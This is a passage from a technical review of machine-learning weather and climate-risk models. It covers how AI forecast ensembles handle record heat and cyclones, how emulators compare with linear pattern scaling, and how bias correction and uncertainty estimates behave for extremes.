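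| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF ensemble, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Error of the average forecast on records | 2.8–4.1 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The correction nearly eliminated the physical ensemble's disadvantage on the first two measures, but those measures cover only days when a record was broken. Both AI models still did better on the Brier score, which also counts false alarms.

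The results here also depended on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and HRES's starting states contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast clearly outperformed the physical ensemble when scored against the starting states, but the results against ERA5 were inconsistent. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provided a more independent check. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, while 62–63% were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble.

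Wessel and colleagues defined records using the years up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 used for 2022 had trained on data through 2021. Some of the heat counted as unprecedented may therefore have had a precedent in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using 1979 to 2021 to define the records. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble for 2022, using a threshold that they moved step by step beyond the old record. Their main score compares the forecast range with the outcome only for values beyond that threshold.

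In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble at the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations above it. The standard deviation here measures how much the monthly maximum varies from year to year. An AI model that couldn't predict temperatures above the record would be unlikely to widen its lead in this way.

The result is weaker than it looks because only 28 cases of such extreme heat occurred, some probably in the same heatwave. Most of the gain also came from fewer false alarms on days without a record, since the physical ensemble predicted such heat more than eight times as often as it occurred. For the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physical ensemble on a measure of the full forecast range. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't show that a model can predict unprecedented heat.

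The cold records provide better evidence of that. At the same distance beyond the old record, 203 cases remained, and all four AI ensembles did better than the physical one on the cases that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average error score on them was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physical ensemble. For wind, only one of the four AI ensembles did better than the physical one at every lead time and distance, and the small GenCast did worse throughout.

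Machine learning models can also underestimate strong winds in tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times. Their storms were closer in strength to those in ERA5, which are too weak, even though both models were further trained on data with stronger storms. A model can therefore learn too low a range of intensities from data that understates storm strength, even if stronger storms occurred in the years the data covers.

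### Cyclones stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of missing extremes. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Comparisons of finished models can't isolate this effect because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers retrained FourCastNet, a 2022 AI weather model, on versions of ERA5 with strong cyclones removed. They then tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest on the hurricane scale.

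They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below about 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds to Category 3 or above, and a pressure below 970 hPa corresponds to Category 5. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

| Training data, 1979 to 2015 | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
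| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Category 3 to 5 storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Category 3 to 5 storms removed from one ocean basin | Storms in that basin intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

The version trained without strong storms did as well as the others on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones. But when it started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A standard accuracy score would not have revealed this problem. An emergency service using the forecast would have prepared for a moderate hurricane, with no sign that the forecast was unreliable. This is strong evidence that this model, at least, cannot extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

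The last row of the table shows a different ability. A model trained without strong Atlantic storms could still predict them from examples in the Pacific, but the examples had to be storms that work in the same way. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air instead of from warm seas, were always in the training data but did not help.

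### Learning from other regions

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), by the same group, examined a real storm that dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in twelve hours on the area around Dubai in April 2024. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS predicted more than 50 mm. FuXi predicted about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

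Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could do this. It could extrapolate from weaker storms around Dubai, or it could apply what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. ERA5 contains many northern hemisphere storms of the same type that brought as much rain or more.

To find out which explanation was right, the researchers trained the finished GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in twelve hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. The new version still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. The original rainfall forecast therefore depended on similar storms elsewhere. This test is slightly less conclusive than the cyclone experiment, because the altered data taught the model a false rule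 about such storms instead of leaving them out. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without them would have cost too much.

*AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, an October 2026 report from the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth at the University of Chicago, where the group works, matches this finding and attributes the models' ability to learning from other regions. The title's claim holds for events that break local records but are of a kind that has happened elsewhere. This ability could be valuable for countries with short weather records, but it gives no reason to expect the same success with events that are unprecedented everywhere, which long-term warming makes more likely.

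GraphCast underpredicted even rainfall amounts within the range of its global training data. That data included a Dubai-type storm with 126 mm of rain in twelve hours, yet for the five heaviest such storms of 2020 to 2023, each with 90 mm or more, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of such storms and partly to smoothing. When a model predicts a sharp peak of rain in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalizes the mistake twice, once where the model predicted rain and once where the rain fell, so a forecast of broad, weak rain scores better.

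### River floods beyond the record

Smoothed rainfall can make a river model's flood estimate too low, and the LSTM's upper limit on predictions can lower it further. This limit depends on the weights, so two LSTMs with the same design can have different limits.

A model can forecast a record flood well even if its predictions have a ceiling. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM using only rainfall data predicted the flood from Hurricane Harvey well, although most of its training data came from times of low flow. This depended on a suitable choice of rain gauges and on regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting quirks in its data. Harvey was a single storm, so the result doesn't show how often such forecasts would succeed.

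Newer global models still struggle with floods that are rare but far from unprecedented, as Li and colleagues found when they rescored the first version of Google's model on ten-year floods. Their test did not separate floods within the training range from those beyond it. The distinction would matter to a flood agency because more training data of the same kind might help the model predict floods within that range but would do little for those beyond it.

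### What reduces the problem

Adding stronger events to the training data has the best-measured effect. In the cyclone experiment, forecasts stalled near 980 hPa without Category 3 to 5 storms in the training data, but came close to the real storm with them. The added storms were reconstructions of real ones, however, and came from the same dataset as the test. Events simulated by a physical model may help less if the simulation is wrong. In the city example, suppose a team adds simulated days of up to 45 °C, but its simulation assumes that losses rise by only 1.5 units per degree above 38 °C. The forest can now predict a loss of 22 at 42 °C, which is much better than 16 but still below the true loss of 24.

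Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show in *Gray Swan Factory* how to simulate events more extreme than any in the record. They took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to find small changes to its starting conditions that would make it more dangerous. The altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using these storms as training data, and the next step would be to test whether a model trained on them forecasts real storms better. Harm is harder to simulate than weather, because a weather model can generate a hotter day but can't estimate how many deaths it would cause.

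Extreme-value methods use statistical theory to estimate how likely values beyond the record are. A common one describes how far values rise above a high threshold u:

chance of exceeding u + y, given that u is exceeded = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale and ξ is the shape, which determines how quickly the chance falls. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). The table gives the chances for days above 35 °C, with σ = 1.5 °C.

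| Shape ξ | Chance that such a day exceeds 37 °C | Chance that it exceeds 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 1 in 106 |
| −0.1 | 24% | 1 in 537 |
| −0.2 | 21% | 1 in 760,000 |

With a short record, an analyst can't reliably distinguish 21% from 26%, but the estimates for 42 °C differ by a factor of about 7,000. These methods remove the hard ceiling, and they show the uncertainty if the analyst reports the whole range. They estimate how often extreme heat will occur, but not on which day or whether losses keep rising at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest building this theory into AI weather models but don't test the idea.

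The corrected ensemble in the study by Wessel and colleagues gives some idea of the trade-off, although its correction used a normal distribution. The correction cut the share of heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member from about 40% to between 9% and 16%. But the ensemble went from predicting too few records to predicting too many, with only 72 observed for every 100 predicted.

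Physical knowledge can help most when it supplies the general form of a relationship and machine learning only corrects it. Suppose an engineer's formula for the city puts losses at 1.8 units per degree above 30 °C. A random forest trained on the formula's errors would learn that it is 1.6 units too low at 38 °C. At 42 °C, the formula gives 21.6 units and the forest can still add 1.6, for a total of 23.2. The forest still can't predict values larger than those it was trained on, but this now limits only the correction, so the shortfall shrinks from 8 units to 0.8.

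Adding a physical rule to a network's training may help less. In a real cyclone, the wind speed closely balances the change in pressure around the centre. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, and Sun and colleagues checked whether that could explain the failure on unseen storms. The version trained on all the data also broke the balance, yet it predicted strong storms fairly well. Enforcing the balance might make the forecasts more realistic, but the lack of balance does not explain why only one version failed.

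The measured gains come mainly from combining complete physical models with AI ones. Messori and colleagues report that such hybrids improve forecasts of many kinds of extremes. In one study they describe, of the July 2023 floods in North China, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a detailed physical model inside the large-scale weather predicted by Pangu-Weather instead of by a US physical model. This extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. AI models predict large-scale patterns well, and the physical model calculated the intensity. However, most hybrid studies concern extremes within the historical range. Messori and colleagues consider both physical constraints and training on simulations of warmer climates largely untested for events beyond that range.

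A team can test any of these remedies on its own data by leaving the strongest events out of training, as in the cyclone experiment. In the city example, it would train on days up to 35 °C and test on days from 36 to 38 °C. A method that already underestimates losses at 38 °C is unlikely to be right at 42 °C. A method that passes the test could still be wrong at 42 °C, because power cuts or overcrowded hospitals may start adding to losses only at temperatures the city has never had.

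## How can a projection of risk decades ahead be tested?

Researchers can test only parts of a projection for the 2080s, because nobody can compare the whole with the outcome for another half-century. They can leave the strongest events out of training and then test the model on them, which shows how it performs on stronger weather than it was trained on. The projection also depends on how the climate, the towns and their defences change before then.

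Researchers usually train a model on past hazards or impacts, then run it again with a climate model's output in place of the observed weather. The published map comes from this second run, but the published score is based on past cases held back from training.

### Two projections for South Korea

Park and Lee (2020), in *Prediction of coastal flooding risk under climate change impacts in South Korea*, reached an AUC of 0.946 with a k-nearest-neighbour model, but this score applies only to the present coast. Their maps for the 2030s to the 2080s, which allow for sea-level rise, show higher risk on the southern coast than on the eastern and western coasts. Because the model relies on the most similar past cases, its estimated flood probability stops rising once rainfall and tides pass the highest values on record.

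A follow-up by Park, Sohn and colleagues (2023), *Adaptation strategies for future coastal flooding*, matched floods from 2003 to 2018 with the rainfall and tide on the day of each flood. A random forest had an AUC of 0.976 on the 30% of cases held back. The paper does not describe a test on later years, although the record is long enough to train on floods up to 2012, for example, and test on the rest.

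The same study compared ways of protecting the coast. The average estimated flood probability was 0.117 without protection, 0.066 with the existing green spaces and 0.056 with the existing sea walls. The team took the effect of green space on runoff from earlier studies, which put the reduction anywhere between 3% and 47%, and represented a sea wall as higher ground. The model did not learn either effect from past floods, so predicting those floods accurately can't validate these assumptions.

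For landslides, Lim and Kim (2022), in *Can Forest-Related Adaptive Capacity Reduce Landslide Risk Attributable to Climate Change?*, trained a random forest on 573 cases, all from 2011, the country's worst landslide year in two decades. Three of the 13 predictors described that year's rainfall. The random forest had an AUC of 0.951 on held-out cases. Lim and Kim then ran it with rainfall from one regional climate model for two years, 2050 and 2092, under a very high emissions scenario.

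With only one year of data, the model could learn that places with heavier rain in 2011 had more landslides, but not how the same slope behaves in wetter and drier years. The two relationships may differ, for example if slopes in rainy districts have already lost their loosest soil. Lim and Kim mention that South Korea's longest rainy season on record caused many more landslides in 2020. Predicting those landslides from 2020 rainfall would have tested whether the pattern across places also holds from year to year, as the projection assumes.

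The choice of years also affects the result. The area in the highest risk class was smaller in 2050 than in 2011. In 2092 it was larger, and the area in the lowest class fell from 49,769 to 26,997 square kilometres. The year 2011 was exceptional, and the team chose 2050 and 2092 because the climate model projected intense rain for them, so the figures compare three unusual years rather than the typical climate of each period.

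A projection that shows almost no change needs testing just as much. An undated poster by Park and Lee, *Flood risk assessment model under climate change impacts using Machine Learning algorithms*, describes a model trained on inland floods from one storm in July 2017. The risk that the model projects barely rises between the 2030s and the 2080s. The risk may be stable, or one storm may have given the model too little variation in rainfall to learn from, so its projections depend almost entirely on terrain. The model's AUC of 0.854 does not distinguish between these explanations.

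### Changes in the weather and changes in the harm it does

Non-stationarity is change over time in the statistics of hazards or in their link to harm. The weather can move outside its old range while a storm of a given strength still does the same damage. The damage from the same storm can also change, because people build more houses, raise a sea wall or install air conditioning. A simple sum contains both:

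expected yearly harm = sum, over all kinds of weather, of (chance of that weather × harm it does)

Projections of risk usually update the probability of a hazard but keep the harm it causes fixed. Suppose a town floods in 2% of years and each flood costs 10 million dollars, so the average loss is 200,000 dollars a year. A climate model correctly projects that the annual chance of a flood will be 4% by 2060.

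| What changes by 2060 | Actual expected loss per year | Projected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chance of a flood | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| The chance, and twice as many houses stand on the floodplain | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| The chance, and raised floors cut the damage by three-quarters | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The projection is wrong in two of the three cases, even though the climate model is perfect in all three. An ordinary test won't reveal these errors, because the floods held back for testing come from the same years and involve the same houses as the floods used for training.

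Fixed maps can also distort what the model learns. If the town grew during the years on record but the map of houses stayed the same, later floods did more damage, and the weather is the only input that can account for the increase. As with better reporting, the model may then attribute the effect of growth to warming and project it forward. The Korean coastal study uses maps of urban land from 2000 and 2009, but its flood records run to 2018.

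Some researchers vary exposure explicitly. García-León and colleagues (2024), as described by Ferrario and colleagues, estimated deaths from heat and cold in Europe for three combinations: today's climate with today's population, today's climate with the future population, and the future climate with the future population. Comparing the first two gives the effect of an ageing and changing population, and comparing the last two gives the effect of climate. Such an estimate still needs an assumption about how well people will cope with the same heat in future.

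Keeping exposure and vulnerability fixed is a reasonable way to estimate how the climate of 2060 would affect a town as it is today, but it is a mistake to present the result as the risk in 2060.

### Why waiting does not settle it

If an event has a yearly chance p, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1-in-100-year flood, the chance of 30 years without one is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If the yearly risk doubles, making it a 1-in-50-year flood, that chance is still 0.98³⁰, or 55%. Thirty years without a flood is therefore very little evidence about whether a town's risk has doubled.

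Seeing a flood wouldn't show whether the risk has doubled either. The chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 26% if the annual risk is still 1 in 100 and 45% if it has doubled to 1 in 50, which is less than twice as high. The town would have to wait 149 years for a 95% chance of seeing even one 1-in-50-year flood, and the climate would keep changing in the meantime.

Pooling records from many places makes a projection easier to test. Across ten independent sites, the expected number of floods in 30 years is three at the old risk and six at the doubled risk, but even at the doubled risk there is a 15% chance of three or fewer. With 100 independent sites, the expected numbers are 30 and 60, so the two risks could usually be told apart. However, neighbouring towns flood in the same storms, so 100 towns on one coast may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Towns that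 build new defences also change the flood risk being measured.

### Training on cool periods and testing on warm ones

Existing records contain both cooler and warmer conditions, so researchers can train a model on the cooler ones and test it on the warmer ones. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) investigated whether seasons can stand in for climate change in such a test. They trained 200 designs of small neural network twice each to estimate monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and air pressure patterns. One version of each design was trained on the cool season and tested on the warm season. The other was trained on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested on data from 2019 to 2025.

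In three of the four regions, the designs that performed better across the change of season also tended to perform better across the 40-year change in climate. A team can therefore use the seasons to choose between designs without waiting for new data. The seasonal test doesn't predict how large the error will be in a warmer climate, and it becomes unreliable where climate change has so far been small compared with seasonal change.

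A model may do badly in summer because summer rain is harder to predict. To allow for this, the team divided each model's error by the error of the same kind of model trained on the test season. If a winter-trained model has an error of 6 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 4, the ratio is 1.5, and the extra 50% error comes from the change in conditions.

The researchers applied this measure to networks that estimate the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes inside a climate model. They trained 336 networks and ran 1,008 tests on seasons not used in their training. The ratio generally rose as the test season differed more from the training season, regardless of region or design.

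They also compared ways of estimating the sunlight and heat radiation that reach the ground. A physical formula with only 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. Separate small networks for clear and cloudy skies kept more of their accuracy than the other networks, and were much more accurate than the formula in that original season. Separating the two helps because clear and cloudy skies each behave much the same all year.

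The seasonal test is fair for models of the atmosphere because the same physical laws apply in January and July. But the same weather can cause different amounts of harm in different seasons. People may suffer more on a hot day in spring than on an equally hot day in August, after they have adjusted to the heat. For a model of deaths or damage, it makes more sense to train on the coolest years and test on the warmest.

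Most of the warmest years are recent, so a model that fails when tested on them may have failed because of the heat, or because the population, the hospitals and the quality of the records had changed. Testing it separately on cool recent years would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model fails on those too, heat alone can't be the reason.

### Treating a climate model's future as the truth

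Projections decades ahead can't yet be checked against observations, so researchers use simulations instead. They train a machine-learning model on some of a physical climate model's simulations of the past and of several possible futures, then check whether it reproduces a simulation they left out. This tests how well the machine-learning model learned the climate model, but it doesn't test whether the climate model itself is accurate.

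The method suits climate emulators, fast models trained to reproduce the output of a slow physical one. In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) estimate that simulating one emissions pathway five times with a physical model could cost about 325,000 dollars in rented computing. An emulator would let a city or an insurer explore many pathways at little cost.

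In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four emulators of five physical models. They first ran the usual test, in which an emulator learns from the past and three emissions scenarios, then predicts a medium one, SSP2-4.5. They then repeated it with other data left out. The table shows how much the temperature error changed from the usual test, as a range over the five physical models. ClimaX is a large network pretrained on climate simulations, and the last column shows results for a version whose pretrained part is kept fixed.

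| Data left out for testing | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX | ClimaX, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | −25% to −9% | −4% to +2% | −8% to −1% | −22% to −13% |
| Low emissions (SSP1-2.6) | +45% to +67% | −4% to +2% | +30% to +135% | +56% to +104% |
| High emissions (SSP3-7.0) | −25% to −11% | −1% to +1% | −1% to +15% | −6% to −1% |
| Very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) | +28% to +69% | −4% to +2% | −1% to +37% | +3% to +26% |

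The drop in error for 2015 to 2023 is poor evidence about the 2080s, because those years directly follow the training data. Leaving out SSP3-7.0 also did little harm, probably because it lies between two other scenarios. Errors mostly grew when the lowest or highest scenario was missing. SSP2-4.5 also lies between other scenarios, so the usual test on it is one of the easier ones.

Each percentage compares errors on two different sets of test data, so some of the change may arise because one set is harder to predict. ClimaX had the lowest errors on 2015 to 2023, so ConvLSTM's stability doesn't make it the best emulator. Navarro and colleagues also recommend repeating the tests from several random starting points, which would show how much of the variation is due to chance. All four designs predate 2025.

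*Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) sets a harder test for newer emulators. The study tunes an emulator on a detailed physical model's simulations of the past, then compares the emulator's daily rainfall extremes with those in ten simulations of 2080 to 2100 by the same physical model. In those simulations, the world is more than 4 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

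### Can an emulator beat a straight line?

An error means more next to the error of a simple method. Lütjens and colleagues compared deep networks with linear pattern scaling, which climate scientists have used for decades. It fits two straight lines:

global warming = a × total CO₂ emitted so far + b

local change = c × global warming + d

The numbers c and d vary by place but are the same in every scenario. The table shows errors on a test from ClimateBench, a widely used benchmark for emulators. The errors are for local averages over 2080 to 2100 in the SSP2-4.5 scenario, scaled so that lower is better.

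| Local quantity | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall (90th percentile) | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 |

The linear method has about 28,000 adjustable parameters, while ClimaX has 108 million. The linear method's success with temperature is unsurprising because local temperature rises almost in proportion to global warming. Rainfall does not change in this proportional way, so a neural network should have had an advantage in predicting it.

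The training data largely explain this. The same climate model gives a different sequence of wet and dry decades each time it runs, and the benchmark averages only three runs, so much of this natural variation remains in the data. A flexible network can fit the variation as if emissions had caused it, while a straight line is not flexible enough to do this.

Lütjens and colleagues then used another climate model with 50 runs per scenario, and compared the linear method with a smaller network that combines a convolutional network with an LSTM. The network predicted local rainfall better once the training data averaged more than about six runs. With all 50, its error was 0.0748 mm a day, about 5% lower than the linear method's 0.0785. Even this gain may be overstated, because the team stopped training the network when its error on the test data stopped improving. For local temperature, the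 linear method was still clearly better, with an error of 0.099 °C against the network's 0.135 °C.

Researchers know that the straight line is a poor guide to the local effects of air pollution and to pathways in which warming peaks and then reverses. But if an emulator is no more accurate than the line on the same data, there is no evidence that the emulator has learned anything more complicated.

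### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An emulator can also reproduce the warming of recent decades without having learned what caused it. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) gives emulators of the atmosphere the same sea surface temperatures and sea ice. According to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026), the emulators are trained on 1979 to 2014, tested on 2015 to 2024, and then run with all sea surfaces 2 °C and 4 °C warmer. The organisers gave them no information about CO₂ because they feared overfitting.

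*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) reports major disagreement among the eight submitted models when the seas are warmed uniformly, so they can't all be right. The test is artificial, though, because real seas warm unevenly.

Even in simulations of the past, temperature trends vary two to six times as much among machine-learning emulators as among physical models, according to *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026). The emulators reproduced the pattern of wind changes but underestimated the regional changes, although those changes were in their training data.

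Most of the emulators also simulated a cooling stratosphere, the layer above the weather, as has happened in reality. The main causes are rising CO₂ and ozone loss, but the emulators received neither as an input. Their cooling must therefore come from a learned correlation with something else that changed over the same years, such as sea temperature. That correlation could fail if ozone recovers while the seas keep warming.

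Training a model on more varied data can help it separate the effects of causes that normally change together. Earlier versions of the Ai2 Climate Emulator were accurate when CO₂ and sea temperature were roughly in balance but failed when one changed without the other. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes a new version trained on simulations with many combinations of the two. It was accurate when they changed independently, and it needed fewer training samples than either of two previous models.

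Models can also be tested on past climates. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) gave an ocean emulator the conditions of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when sunlight had a different seasonal pattern. The emulator captured regional features of the change in upper-ocean temperature. Because the conditions stayed within the range of its training data, the test covers a new cause of change without new extremes, and it can't establish how the emulator would handle a much warmer ocean.

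Models of harm have no such remedy, because nobody can rerun the past century with warming but without population growth or better reporting.

### What bias correction and downscaling do to extremes

Even a sound model of harm will give inaccurate results if its climate inputs are distorted. Climate-model output is usually too coarse to describe conditions in a single town, and it differs systematically from local measurements. Researchers therefore use downscaling, which derives local detail from coarse data, and bias correction, which adjusts the output so that its statistics match observations.

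The simplest bias correction shifts the average. Suppose a city's average summer maximum is 30 °C and its hottest 1% of days reach 38 °C, but a climate model gives 27 °C and 33 °C for these. Adding 3 °C corrects the average but leaves the hot days at 36 °C, which is 2 °C too cool. Ferrario and colleagues therefore favour methods such as quantile mapping, which replaces each simulated value with the observed value of the same rank, so the model's 33 °C becomes 38 °C.

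Quantile mapping can distort the simulated warming. For example, suppose the correction widens the model's gap between average and hot days from 6 °C to 8 °C. If the mapping continues in a straight line, 3 °C of simulated warming becomes 4 °C. The extra degree comes from correcting day-to-day variation, and an error in that variation is no reason to think that the model also warms too slowly.

Correcting each variable separately leaves errors in how the variables occur together. Suppose that, out of 1,000 summer days, 40 are among both the hottest 100 and the most humid 100 in the observations, but only 15 are in the climate model. Quantile mapping changes the values but not their order, so the corrected data still have only 15 such days. The distributions of temperature and humidity each match the observations, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the error. A model of heat deaths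 would then receive too few days that are both hot and humid. Ferrario and colleagues recommend methods that correct several variables together.

Wan, Lopez-Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning*, measured such errors for two standard methods, BCSD and STAR-ESDM, and for their own generative model, GenFocal. GenFocal's training data covered 1980 to 1999, and the final test covered 2010 to 2019. For US summers, both standard methods underestimated the most extreme values of the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity. But they overestimated the number of five-day hot spells in the East and Midwest, so the direction of a method's error for single days does not reliably indicate its error for longer events.

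GenFocal reduced the average error in the 99th percentile of the heat index by more than 35%. Its error in how strongly extreme heat and humidity coincide was 44% lower, and its error in the number of hot spells was 44% lower than BCSD's and 57% lower than STAR-ESDM's. The test decade was only slightly warmer than the training years, so these gains support using it for the next few decades more than for the end of the century.

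The team compared GenFocal's results for 2080 with those of a detailed physical model of the western United States. The physical model projected that hot days would warm slightly in coastal San Diego and much more in inland cities such as Phoenix and Albuquerque. GenFocal gave a similar pattern, while the standard methods warmed all the cities by nearly the same amount. But GenFocal and the physical model both took their large-scale climate from the same global model, so comparing them can't reveal errors in that global model.

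### Large ensembles and storylines

Simulations can more easily supply the rare events that are too scarce to test a projection by waiting. A single-model initial-condition large ensemble runs one climate model many times from slightly different starting states, so the runs differ only through natural variation. Fifty runs of the same 30 years give 1,500 simulated years, in which a 1-in-100-year event should occur about 15 times, or about 30 times if its risk has doubled to 1 in 50. Researchers then have enough cases to see whether the risk has doubled in that model's climate and to study events in which two extremes coincide.

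More runs of one model can't correct its mistakes. Wan and colleagues, for example, used GenFocal to generate 8,000 Atlantic hurricane seasons for the 2010s and another 8,000 for the 2050s, and projected more storms reaching the US East Coast. With so many seasons, chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase, but they all depend on one global climate model. GenFocal was also trained on ERA5, in which tropical cyclones are too weak. Running several climate models many times each shows how much the projection depends on the choice of model as well as on chance.

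A climate model's accuracy for the present day can help identify where to trust it less. Ferrario and colleagues cite a study by Ridder and colleagues (2021) in which recent climate models reproduced the co-occurrence of extreme wind and rain well over North America, Europe and Asia, but poorly over Australia. A risk model for Australia based on these climate models would have the same weakness, even if it fit past damage well.

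Some dangerous events are too rare or too poorly simulated to study even with a large ensemble. For these events, planners can use a storyline, a physically plausible sequence of events that they trace to its consequences without giving it a probability. They might take a storm that once struck the town, add a higher sea and heavier rain, and assume it arrives before repairs from a previous flood are finished. Researchers can test whether each step is physically possible, and local officials can judge whether the pumps, roads and shelters would cope.

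Lim and Kim's maps are easier to defend as a stress test of Korean slopes, because a single year chosen for its intense rain is reasonable for that purpose but a poor estimate of the climate of the 2090s. An insurer couldn't set a premium from such a test because it gives no probability, but a forestry agency could use it to decide which slopes to inspect first.

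## Are the models' uncertainty estimates and explanations good enough for decisions?

The models' uncertainty estimates and explanations are good enough for many decisions about ordinary conditions, but mostly not for decisions about extremes. The uncertainty ranges tend to be about right on average but too narrow for the rare events that do the most harm. Explanations of a model's predictions can show that the model is faulty, but a planner can't use them to work out what would happen if a town built a sea wall.

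Stated probabilities matter because many decisions depend on them. Suppose a town can put up flood barriers for $20,000 and avoid $200,000 of damage in a flood. On average, the barriers save money whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. If a model gives a 5% chance on days when the true chance is 15%, the town will leave the barriers down when it should put them up.

### Chance, ignorance and calibration

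Aleatory uncertainty comes from irreducible chance and noise, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or a wrong model. Ferrario and colleagues classify sensor errors and missing satellite observations as aleatory, and biased training data and the choice of model structure as epistemic. A town can reduce epistemic uncertainty about a river by collecting more flood records, but it needs a safety margin for aleatory uncertainty, such as exactly where a thunderstorm will form next month.

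A model is calibrated when events occur about as often as it predicts. If it gives a 30% chance of flooding on each of 200 days, floods should occur on about 60 of them. A calibrated 90% range should contain the outcome about nine times out of ten. Researchers call the share of outcomes inside the range its coverage.

A calibrated model can still be useless for decisions. For example, a model that gives the long-run average chance of a flood every day is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to act. Forecasters therefore also want narrow ranges. The interval score measures both calibration and narrowness by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range, so lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. A range of 10 to 20 mm of rain scores 10 if 15 mm falls, but 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 if 23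 mm falls.

### Four ways to produce a range

| Method | How it produces a range | What it assumes | How it can fail in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Calculates the spread of the functions that fit both the data and a rule for how similar nearby cases are | The same rule holds everywhere | The range stops widening at a limit learned from the training data |
| Ensemble | Trains several models and measures how much they disagree | Models disagree where they are wrong | Models trained on the same data share the same mistake |
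| Dropout sampling | Switches off random parts of one network and repeats the prediction many times | The reduced networks cover the plausible alternatives | All the reduced networks have the same gaps in their training |
| Conformal prediction | Adds a margin taken from the model's errors on held-back data | New cases are like the held-back ones | Errors grow but the margin does not |

A standard Gaussian process gives wider uncertainty ranges as conditions move away from its training data, so it is easy to overlook that this widening has a limit. If temperatures in the training data had a standard deviation of 5 °C, the model's uncertainty estimate levels off at about 5 °C, however unusual the new conditions are. That is too low if the new climate is more variable than the old one.

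Dropout sampling takes little compute because it needs only one trained network. Ferrario and colleagues list uses in weather, storm-surge and flood models. In *Uncertainties of Satellite-based Essential Climate Variables from Deep Learning* (2024), ranges of one standard deviation from this method were too wide, containing 72% to 80% of outcomes compared with the 68% expected from a normal distribution. Ranges of three standard deviations were slightly too narrow, containing 99.2% to 99.6% compared with an expected 99.7%.

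### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

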